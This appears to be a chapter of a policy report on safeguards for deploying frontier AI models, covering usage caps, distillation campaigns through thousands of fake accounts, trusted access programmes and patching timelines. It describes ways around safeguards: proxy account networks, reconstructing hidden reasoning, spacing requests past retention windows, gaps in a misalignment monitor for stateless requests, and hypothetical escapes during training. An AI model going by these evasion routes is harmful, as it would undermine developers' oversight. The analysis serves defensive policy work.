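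Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation. Microsoft expected few people to notice, since most found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

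Microsoft began to relax the limits within days. It first raised them to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* reports that the daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February and later to 120, with eight turns per session. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports that by 25 March users had 20 turns per session and 200 per day, which was four times the original limits of about five weeks earlier.

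The session limit directly addressed the cause Microsoft had identified. The daily limit was less relevant to it, since Bing already cleared the conversation between sessions. Neither would have done much against deliberate misuse, because users can easily get around session resets. Microsoft also relaxed the limits quickly, which shows that a cap may be only temporary, especially if the product is new and the company wants people to use it.

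### One operation with thousands of accounts

A limit per account is much less effective when one person controls many accounts. If an attacker has k accounts and each allows m tries, the number of tries in the formula becomes n = k × m. With 100 tries per account and p = 0.001, the chance of success is 9.5% with one account, 63% with ten, and 99.3% with 50.

The best evidence that people do this on a large scale comes from distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but competitors can also distil them without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

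| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by agents |

The figures are consistent with Anthropic's total of over 16 million exchanges, and they average roughly 690 exchanges per account. Use varied widely between accounts, however. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, and if there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

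In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). This comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach in ordinary work. A daily cap per account low enough to stop the campaign would also have kept many paying customers from using Claude for their normal work.

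Bans on individual accounts didn't stop these operations either. Anthropic describes proxy services that resell access to AI models through large networks of accounts and replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

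Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and the three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported them in February. However, Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek employees to a committee of the US Congress. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, also describes such campaigns. It adds that the operators spread requests across several providers and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. Who ran the accounts matters little for judging usage limits, since anyone with enough money could use the same methods.

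Another danger of distillation, Anthropic warns, is that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and its abilities could spread freely if someone publishes its weights. The campaigns Anthropic describes targeted coding and reasoning rather than weapons, but coding skill is also useful for hacking.

Anthropic responds mainly by finding connections between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, these included shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. The company also tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced data harvesting by around 90 to 99%. Even a 99% reduction would leave 288,000 exchanges from a campaign the size of the one linked to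 Alibaba, nearly twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Someone seeking a single exploit or protocol would need only a small fraction of those exchanges.

### From extra monitoring to a ban

A developer can also respond to what an account has already done. OpenAI uses automated systems to identify accounts whose activity in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity passes a set threshold. It then reviews them more closely, sometimes with human reviewers, and can choose from several measures of increasing severity:

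1. Monitor the account more closely.
2. Apply stricter blocking to its requests.
3. Ask the user to apply for a trusted access programme.
4. Remove access to the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities.
5. Suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI does not have to take the steps in order. When a user of an API application seems suspicious, OpenAI may also delay an answer while it runs extra checks, then release the whole answer or block it before the user sees any text.

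The time that enforcement takes can matter as much as the final penalty. Under the rules OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI withdraws the organisation's access to the model. If each try has a probability of success of p = 0.001, an attacker capped at 100 tries a day would have a 50% chance of succeeding within the week. A cap of ten tries a day would lower that to 7%. A cap and a ban therefore work better together, as long as the attacker cannot return with a new account.

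#### Finding the right person to block

A company that builds a product on an API may send requests for thousands of people through one account. If one of those people tries to develop a weapon, banning the account would cut off all the others.

OpenAI lets these companies attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code for the person who made it. A company can create the code by hashing the person's email address, which turns it into characters that do not reveal the address. OpenAI can then block the person without learning who they are. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access for a whole organisation that has not provided these identifiers. If the organisation has provided them, OpenAI can suspend just the one person instead, after warnings and human review.

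The identifiers are optional in OpenAI's general safety guidance, and their reliability depends on the company that supplies them. A blocked person can get a new identifier by opening a new account with the application, so OpenAI tells companies to prevent this. Mistaken blocks can also be hard to correct. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier under its biology checks, but customers suspended under its cybersecurity checks can appeal to regain access before the usual seven days are over.

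Account enforcement is also weak against attackers who steal a trustworthy customer's credentials. The stolen account may have a long, clean history, and a ban punishes the victim. OpenAI requires customers of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model that it rates as Critical, to list the internet addresses from which they will send requests. A stolen key should then be of little use unless the thief has also broken into the customer's network.

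### Limits on form

#### Fine-tuning

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the weights. The customer supplies training examples, and the developer trains a separate version on its own computers. Since a small number of harmful examples can undo refusal training, an attacker could use this service to get a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

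O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could stop offering fine-tuning or withdraw particular fine-tuned versions. Developers can withdraw these versions because they stay on the developers' own computers. This is more precise than closing the fine-tuning service, but developers first have to find out which versions are dangerous.

OpenAI says it is closing its self-service fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July, it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no safety reason for the change, so it is not evidence that the company found fine-tuning too dangerous to offer. The closure still removes one way to weaken the safeguards on OpenAI's models, though versions that customers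 have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

#### Hidden reasoning and token probabilities

A developer can make a model harder to copy by returning less information with each answer. Modern models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and this text is valuable for training another model to reason. The developer can hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

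Hiding the reasoning does not stop a user from asking for something similar. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic has therefore built classifiers to detect such requests. The model's response may differ from its original reasoning but can still be useful as training data.

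Token probabilities also help people copy a model. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. If an API returns these probabilities, a copier can see, for example, that the model gave one word 70% and another 25%, which reveals more than the chosen word alone. Withholding them makes copying less efficient, but it also makes it harder for honest developers to measure how confident the model is, and it doesn't stop someone who only wants the model's answer.

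#### Regions and customers

Some developers refuse to serve certain countries or companies, partly because of government export controls. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. OpenAI prohibits direct access from China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its services from countries where it operates. According to 台灣產經新聞網, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

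A rule based on location is easier to enforce but leaves this route open. Anthropic's ownership rule formally prohibits it, but the companies Anthropic accuses were already excluded under its policy and, by Anthropic's account, used proxy services to gain access. The US agencies describe a grey market of such services, known as "transfer stations", that disguise where requests come from.

Regional restrictions probably still make large-scale use more expensive and less reliable. They also give a developer grounds to close an account without proving that any particular request was harmful. But they do little to stop someone who needs only a few answers, and they exclude legitimate researchers and businesses in the affected countries.

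### What the interface lets a developer monitor

An API usually has several endpoints, which are addresses that accept different kinds of requests. The choice of endpoints affects safety because some let the developer see much more clearly what a model is doing.

OpenAI's misalignment monitor, which looks for actions that go beyond a user's instructions, works differently in each of Astra's interfaces.

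| Interface | Does the monitor run? | Can it stop the task? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes, and the user can sometimes review and resume it |
| Responses API, with stored reasoning or an open connection | Yes | Yes, but the task cannot resume |
| Responses API, with stateless requests | Yes, and it can send alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

A stateless request includes whatever earlier text the customer chooses to send, but it has no lasting identifier connecting it to previous requests. The monitor can examine each request, so it may detect a problem, but it cannot link the requests into one task or identify which conversation to pause. If an agent deletes files over 20 requests, the monitor may raise several alerts, but the customer's own staff or software must stop the agent.

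In the older Chat Completions API, Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. This presumably makes long, complicated actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. OpenAI's separate misuse monitor still covers all conversations.

A developer could avoid these gaps by offering its most dangerous model only through interfaces that link requests. Some customers would have to rewrite their software, and others would object to the developer storing their conversations. In OpenAI's API, for example, customers who do not want their data stored can use the Responses and Chat Completions endpoints, but not the Conversations endpoint, which keeps conversations until the customer deletes them.

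### Data retention and privacy

Many businesses want zero data retention, which means the developer discards each request and answer after processing. Lawyers, banks and hospitals often have strict duties about who may see their clients' information. But without records, a developer cannot compare today's requests with last week's or look for one project spread across several accounts. OpenAI's analysis of threats to Astra includes attackers who combine permissible steps from different sessions and accounts into something harmful.

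#### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for these models and their successors, including versions 5.1 and 5.2. Automated systems check the stored data for harmful activity. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. Customers can still use older models without retention.

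Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives stolen credentials as one reason for the rule. Each of a thief's requests may look normal, and only a comparison with the customer's usual behaviour shows that something is wrong. This is a good argument for keeping data, but it does not establish how long to keep it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never explains why the period should be 30 days.

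Patient attackers can get around a fixed retention period by spacing out their requests. If someone divides a project into ten requests and sends one a week, the project takes nine weeks, and a 30-day record never contains more than five of the requests. Retention is more useful against attackers who are in a hurry or who need so many requests that spacing them out would take years.

#### OpenAI's zero-retention commitment

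OpenAI also keeps API data for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can choose zero retention. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to keep offering this option for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this plan with Anthropic's requirement to log data.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its existing safeguards for zero-data-retention customers assess each interaction separately. It developed Private Safety Processing to look for patterns across interactions. The data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, where automated systems analyse it. If they detect a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, but not the conversation. The customer receives the full alert and can share the conversation to appeal.

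OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It can then keep and manually review content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. Although this is fair to innocent customers, it would also warn any customer that was misusing the models.

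#### Storing the data with the customer

Anthropic moved towards a similar compromise on 1 September, after working with more than 100 customers. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models until the system was ready. By 23 November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

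The two systems differ in who acts on an alert. OpenAI receives a limited signal that it can use to restrict an account. Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. A bank that learns of a stolen key has a strong reason to act quickly, and its staff may already have clearance to read the relevant documents. But as Help Net Security notes, the customer now has to provide staff to handle the alerts.

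Anthropic's arrangement would work badly if the customer were the attacker, or if the employee who received the alerts were involved in the attack. The developer would then have to rely more on safeguards that act immediately, such as classifiers. OpenAI already does this in its cybersecurity checks, which add blocks on individual requests for customers with zero data retention. Those customers keep more of their privacy, but their legitimate requests are more likely to be blocked if they look suspicious in isolation.

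## Who should be given the full capability?

Usage limits and API restrictions burden honest customers as well as attackers. A developer can reduce this burden by giving users different levels of access, so that a hospital's security team can get help that an anonymous customer cannot.

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep the weights on their own computers, let people use the model only through a controlled interface, and grant each user only the access they need. This works only if users cannot remove the restrictions by altering or reverse engineering the model, so Shevlane favoured cloud services over software that runs on the customer's own hardware.

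A trusted access programme applies this idea to dangerous capabilities. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran such programmes for cybersecurity, and OpenAI also ran one for biology. The main argument for the cybersecurity programmes is that early access lets defenders repair software before attackers can exploit it. So far, defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them, especially in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

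### How a trusted access programme works

Users first have to apply and show who they are. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added more tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as cybersecurity defenders. Users in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to do security work better and refuse it less often.

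An identity check shows who someone is, but not what they intend to do. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google also runs background checks on organisations that apply, looking at their security history and record of ethical conduct. Such checks presumably favour established companies over new ones, which have little history to examine.

The next step is to secure the accounts, since anyone who takes one over gains its owner's access. Google requires each user to log in individually with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot capture and reuse, such as a physical security key. OpenAI gives individual members only standard access unless they turn on its Advanced Account Security.

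Members also have to accept limits on how they use the model. Fairwind partners may simulate attacks with authorisation, analyse malicious software and take programs apart to see how they work, but only for defence or academic research. Only a partner's internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams may use the cyber model. (Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.) The partner must track its employees' use and may not share or resell access.

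It is hard for a developer to check whether a partner follows rules like these. A penetration test and a real attack can involve identical requests, and the only difference may be a contract the developer has never seen. The developer therefore depends heavily on the partner to be honest and to control its own staff.

Monitoring continues after admission. OpenAI still blocks the highest-risk requests from members of its programmes and can restrict or ban their accounts. Removing a member is probably easier to justify than banning an ordinary customer, because the member agreed to specific terms and can go back to the standard version of the model.

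### The programmes of 2026

Developers can give approved users the full capability by relaxing the safeguards for them on the model everyone uses, or by giving them a different model.

| Programme | Who is admitted | What members get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations from April, and about 150 more from June | Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release generally | Access is for securing important software |
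| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security professionals with a legitimate purpose | Anthropic's models without certain cyber safeguards | Other safeguards stay on |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Vetted organisations and individuals, in phases | More help with dual-use security work | Monitoring, and blocks on work outside the programme's scope |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Vetted organisations | Some higher-risk, dual-use biology answers | Monitoring, and blocks on the highest-risk help |
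| Fairwind (Google) | Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and later Argon without cyber guardrails | Defensive and research use by internal security teams |

Glasswing's original members build and maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the larger group in June. The Cyber Verification Program covers more ordinary security work, such as penetration testing, and applicants do not have to run critical infrastructure.

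Fairwind is much larger than Glasswing. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reported that Fairwind had more than 650 partners when it launched on 2 September. The partners received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws, writes repairs and checks them.

OpenAI's biology programme is stricter about who can join, since it admits organisations but not individuals. OpenAI examines the institution and its intended use, then allows some dual-use help that its monitors would otherwise block. A software company that finds a flaw can remove it with an update, but a laboratory can't remove people's vulnerability to a dangerous virus by learning how it works. Early access may still speed up vaccines and diagnostic tests, but these take much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. The case for the biology programme therefore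 rests mainly on the value of the research, unlike the case for the cyber programmes.

### What Daybreak Blue unlocks

OpenAI has measured how much Daybreak Blue changes what its models will do. One test used requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real by exploiting it. Another covered red-teaming, in which security staff imitate an attacker.

| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
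|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. The large differences between the two levels of access come from the safeguards. The gap between standard and trusted access is wider for Astra than for Sol, because Astra completes slightly fewer of these tasks for ordinary users and more for vetted ones. This is the pattern one would expect if OpenAI tightened the general version and relied more on vetting.

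Daybreak Blue leaves some blocks in place. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests. OpenAI presents the figure as evidence that the remaining blocks work. The figure is consistent with that, but it does not show how many of the unfinished requests were harmful, or how many Astra tried and failed to complete.

The 92% figure matters more for judging the risk. A proof-of-concept exploit helps a defender decide which flaw to fix first, but it also gives an attacker much of what they need. OpenAI can't allow the defensive use without allowing most of the offensive use, so the safety of Daybreak Blue depends largely on who has access to it.

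*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave full access to Astra's cyber abilities to a very small group of "alpha testers", which included the US government and companies in the existing trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to watch how they used the model, adjust its safeguards, and then expand access through Daybreak Blue.

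### Argon's phased release

Google used Fairwind as the first stage of releasing Gemini 4 Argon, its next leading model. According to Google's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that Argon without mitigations was approaching the company's thresholds for significant help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons information.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* reports that Google gave a version without cyber guardrails to its own teams and Fairwind's defenders. Everyone else had to wait while Google strengthened the safeguards and adjusted them in response to early testers' feedback, so the first phase also served as a trial of the general release.

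The wait lasted about two weeks. On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers through its API and to subscribers of its AI Pro and Ultra plans, which start at $20 a month in the US, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Businesses also got access. Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Argon」を一般公開* (2026) reports that security teams could still apply to Fairwind for the version without cyber guardrails. Google also planned to admit hundreds more partners, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

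Fairwind members had two weeks of exclusive use and a longer exemption from the cyber guardrails. The exemption is probably worth more, because two weeks is enough to scan a lot of code but rarely enough to repair everything the scan finds.

### Do defenders get a head start?

Early access helps defenders only if they can finish the whole repair in time:

time to find + time to confirm and report + time to write a fix + time to install it < time until attackers have a comparable tool

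Powerful models have greatly shortened the first step. Most of the evidence on the others comes from Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026.

#### Flaws in the partners' own software

Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

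The update doesn't give a total for repairs, so the figure of 10,000 flaws shows only how many the partners had to fix. The clearest success is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may come from a more thorough search.

Companies can patch their own code quickly because they don't have to persuade anyone else to act. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which was already available to the public. This suggests that defenders can get much of the benefit without exclusive access to a stronger model.

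#### Flaws in open-source software

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), covers these scans but not the partners' private code. By 2 November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, including 3,225 that it sent without this outside review. The projects had patched 629.

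The security company VulnCheck got a lower number of fixes by counting entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list that tracks individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed and listed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

| Date of count | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on Anthropic's dashboard | Fixed, in VulnCheck's count of the ledger |
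|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | No count |
| September | About 2,300, from the ledger | 421 | 202 |
| November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The May figures come from the dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026), and the September figures come from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity, who made both of VulnCheck's counts, has a commercial interest in the subject, working for a company that sells vulnerability information, but anyone can inspect the ledger.

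The two sources give nearly the same number of reports, since VulnCheck's two November figures add up to 5,083, but they differ on how many flaws were fixed. Between September and November, the dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208 and the ledger's by only 15. Garrity wonders whether AI helped compile the ledger with too little human review. The ledger may also be slower to record fixes because Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw until its disclosure window closes. By either count, maintainers had fixed at most about one in eight of the reported findings.

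That share understates their progress in some ways. Anthropic sent many of the reports recently, and it normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It may also miss patches that a project released without an announcement. But time does not explain everything. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 40% of those early reports after more than five months. (Anthropic may since have withdrawn some of the early reports or marked them as duplicates, which would make the true share somewhat higher.)

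Not every report needs a fix, either. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. Outside firms confirmed a much larger share of reviewed findings, 94.2%, but curl is only one project, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers can therefore waste a lot of effort even when the confirmation rate is high.

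Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Of the findings both had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers classed 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. The early headline numbers for open-source projects relied partly on Claude's ratings, so they probably exaggerated both the danger of the flaws and the benefit of finding them.

Anthropic accepts that people, not models, now limit the pace. By May, some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports. In October it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine notes that this also moves some of the work of checking reports from Anthropic to the maintainers.

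#### Getting a fix to users

A published fix protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw that an Anthropic researcher reported in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The flaw let an attacker take full control of some servers without logging in, and Claude wrote a working exploit to prove it.

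The repair changed only four lines of code. The kernel's developers released it in mid-October. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute their own versions of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable. A security researcher found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature. He also saw what seemed to be scans for the flaw, although Hackaday had seen no mass attacks by 6 November.

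Large companies can be slow to install updates even after a supplier releases them. A Red Hat executive estimated in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability. Anthropic put the average time to write a patch for a serious flaw at two weeks, which presumably excludes flaws that no one has patched. Writing and installing a patch together take about 54 days, not counting the time to find and confirm the flaw.

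Argon's 13 days of exclusive use were much shorter than an average repair. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. That would have been just enough time for an average repair if the partners had found and confirmed the flaw within the first few days.

The final deadline for defenders comes when attackers get a model about as skilled as the guarded one but without effective safeguards, through a reliable jailbreak, a stolen account or an open-weight release. The general release of the guarded model doesn't give attackers this, because they still have to get past its blocks. Defenders can't know the date in advance, but Anthropic predicted in May that many companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview.

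An October project by OpenAI shows how quickly a large backlog of flaws can build up. According to Hackaday, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel and produced 948 working exploits that turn an ordinary account into full control of a computer. This cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 per exploit. In the ten days the project took, other contributors patched more than 100 other kernel flaws of this type. Even at that rate, maintainers working only on OpenAI's findings would need about three months to patch 948 separate flaws, or less if some exploits share a flaw.

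#### How much the restricted model adds

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project a "fantastic PR move" and rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust its results without seeing the details, and noted that almost none of the flaws found had been patched.

Anthropic has since published more details in its ledger, but the criticism of slow patching still applies. The evidence on how much more capable Mythos models are than Opus models is mixed. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws in Firefox. But when Anthropic later compared Mythos 5 with Opus 5, the two were almost equally good at finding flaws, and Mythos 5 was clearly better only at exploiting them.

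If that comparison holds more generally, restricted access mainly helps with confirming flaws and deciding which are dangerous, which is useful when maintainers have more reports than they can read. Someone still has to write and install the repair. Google has tried to speed up the repair step by combining its cyber model with CodeMender, which Flynn says can produce a verified patch in minutes instead of weeks. For open-source software, a maintainer still has to review the patch and users have to update.

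Early access has given a head start to organisations that can repair and update their own software quickly, as Mozilla did. The advantage is much smaller for volunteer projects and companies that update slowly, and a large number of reports may delay the most urgent fixes.

### Small maintainers and other countries

Trusted access programmes favour organisations that are already well protected. A large bank has security staff, a legal department and a record for the developer to check. The bank may also depend on a free program maintained by one unpaid person who has none of these. According to TechTarget, some critical open-source projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, or none.

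Anthropic responds by scanning such projects on their behalf and supporting groups that help maintainers sort through reports. IBM and Red Hat have also offered labour through their Lightwell project, with a promised $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the project had fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in important Java libraries. That is nearly two-thirds of the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard.

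These efforts weaken the objection but do not remove it. Lightwell's most tailored service, which adapts fixes to older versions of software, is for selected corporate customers. A small organisation running the same old version may have to wait or do the work itself. Access to a stronger model would not help a volunteer much if they have no time to use it. Paying maintainers might improve security more than admitting more people to an access programme.

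The gap in access between countries is harder to close. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that Glasswing's June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, which leaves out most countries. OpenAI is also restricting its programme for users in places it considers high-risk. Everyone can benefit when a partner fixes shared software such as a browser. But a hospital in an excluded country gets no help with software that only local hospitals use, which attackers can target from anywhere.

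Admitting more countries would also give more governments and companies access to attack tools. One compromise is for a developer or a trusted partner to run the scans and share only the findings. Wiz, a security company, uses Argon in this way to scan critical public infrastructure for free. Its customers don't need access to the model, but they must trust Wiz with knowledge of their weaknesses.

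### Companies as gatekeepers

A developer that runs an access programme decides which organisations can defend themselves with its best tools, and it also earns money from those organisations. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Google tells Fairwind applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team, or to sign up if they are not yet customers.

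Charging for restricted access gives companies a reason to favor customers who pay well over those who most need protection. It might also tempt them to exaggerate a model's danger, since scarce access is easier to sell, or to relax their vetting to increase sales. Outsiders would struggle to notice any of this. For example, OpenAI declined to name Astra's first testers, although publishing the list could show attackers whom to target.

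Leaving some of the choice to developers has practical advantages. They understand their models' abilities best, and they can watch for misuse on their own computers. Charging for access also helps pay for the vetting and monitoring. Defenders outside the programmes can still get some help, since any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models.

None of this requires developers to have the final say, however. They could publish their admission criteria, report how many applicants of each kind they reject, and let an independent body hear appeals. A government could choose the members instead, but many governments use software flaws for spying as well as defence, and an agency with full access might prefer to keep a flaw secret. A rule that permits only defensive use does little unless someone outside the agency can check whether it reports the flaws it finds.

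### Stolen and misused accounts

OpenAI's analysis of threats to Astra includes both people using stolen accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved work. Either could be more dangerous than an ordinary attacker, because the programme has already removed many of the blocks for them. Someone with access to Daybreak Blue may not need a jailbreak to get a proof-of-concept exploit.

The risk of a stolen account grows with the size of the programme. If each member organisation has an independent 0.1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance of at least one stolen account is about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and 48% with 650. The 0.1% is an assumption, and an organisation with thousands of users could face a much higher risk than one with a small security team. But a developer that admits many more members also needs to improve account security to keep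 the overall risk from growing. If the number of members doubles, each member's risk has to fall by about half.

Strong login checks reduce the chance of theft but do little against a dishonest employee, who can log in normally. Limiting access to a few internal teams helps, as does Google's requirement that partners track their employees' use. A developer can also unlock only what each member needs. For instance, a team that repairs software could get help finding and confirming flaws in its own code, but not help attacking a live network.

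Monitoring trusted users is difficult because their legitimate work looks suspicious. A classifier that flagged every exploit would constantly interrupt them, but if it ignored exploits, it would miss someone using a stolen account. A more promising approach is to compare an account's activity with its usual work, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for retaining data. If a team that normally studies its own web server starts developing attacks on a power grid, the developer has good reason to pause access and call someone at the organisation. This won't catch a thief who copies the team's normal habits, so the developer still needs to block the most dangerous requests for everyone.

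## When is a model held back, paused or withdrawn?

Trusted access, blocking and usage limits all leave the model available to some users. A developer that doubts these measures will work can instead stop some or all use of the model.

| Step | What it prevents that narrower restrictions may miss | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying release | Misuse by customers, including through jailbreaks that testers have not found | Accidents, misuse or theft inside the company |
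| Suspending internal use | Harm by agents working for employees | Escapes during training, theft of the weights |
| Pausing training | Escapes during training, and further growth in dangerous abilities | Misuse of versions that already exist |
| Withdrawing a released model | Further misuse by customers, even those with a working jailbreak | Harm from answers or weights that people already have |

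Holding back, pausing or withdrawing a model does not depend on recognising harmful requests, but it also stops legitimate work. These steps are usually temporary, so the developer has to decide what would justify ending them.

### Delayed releases from GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

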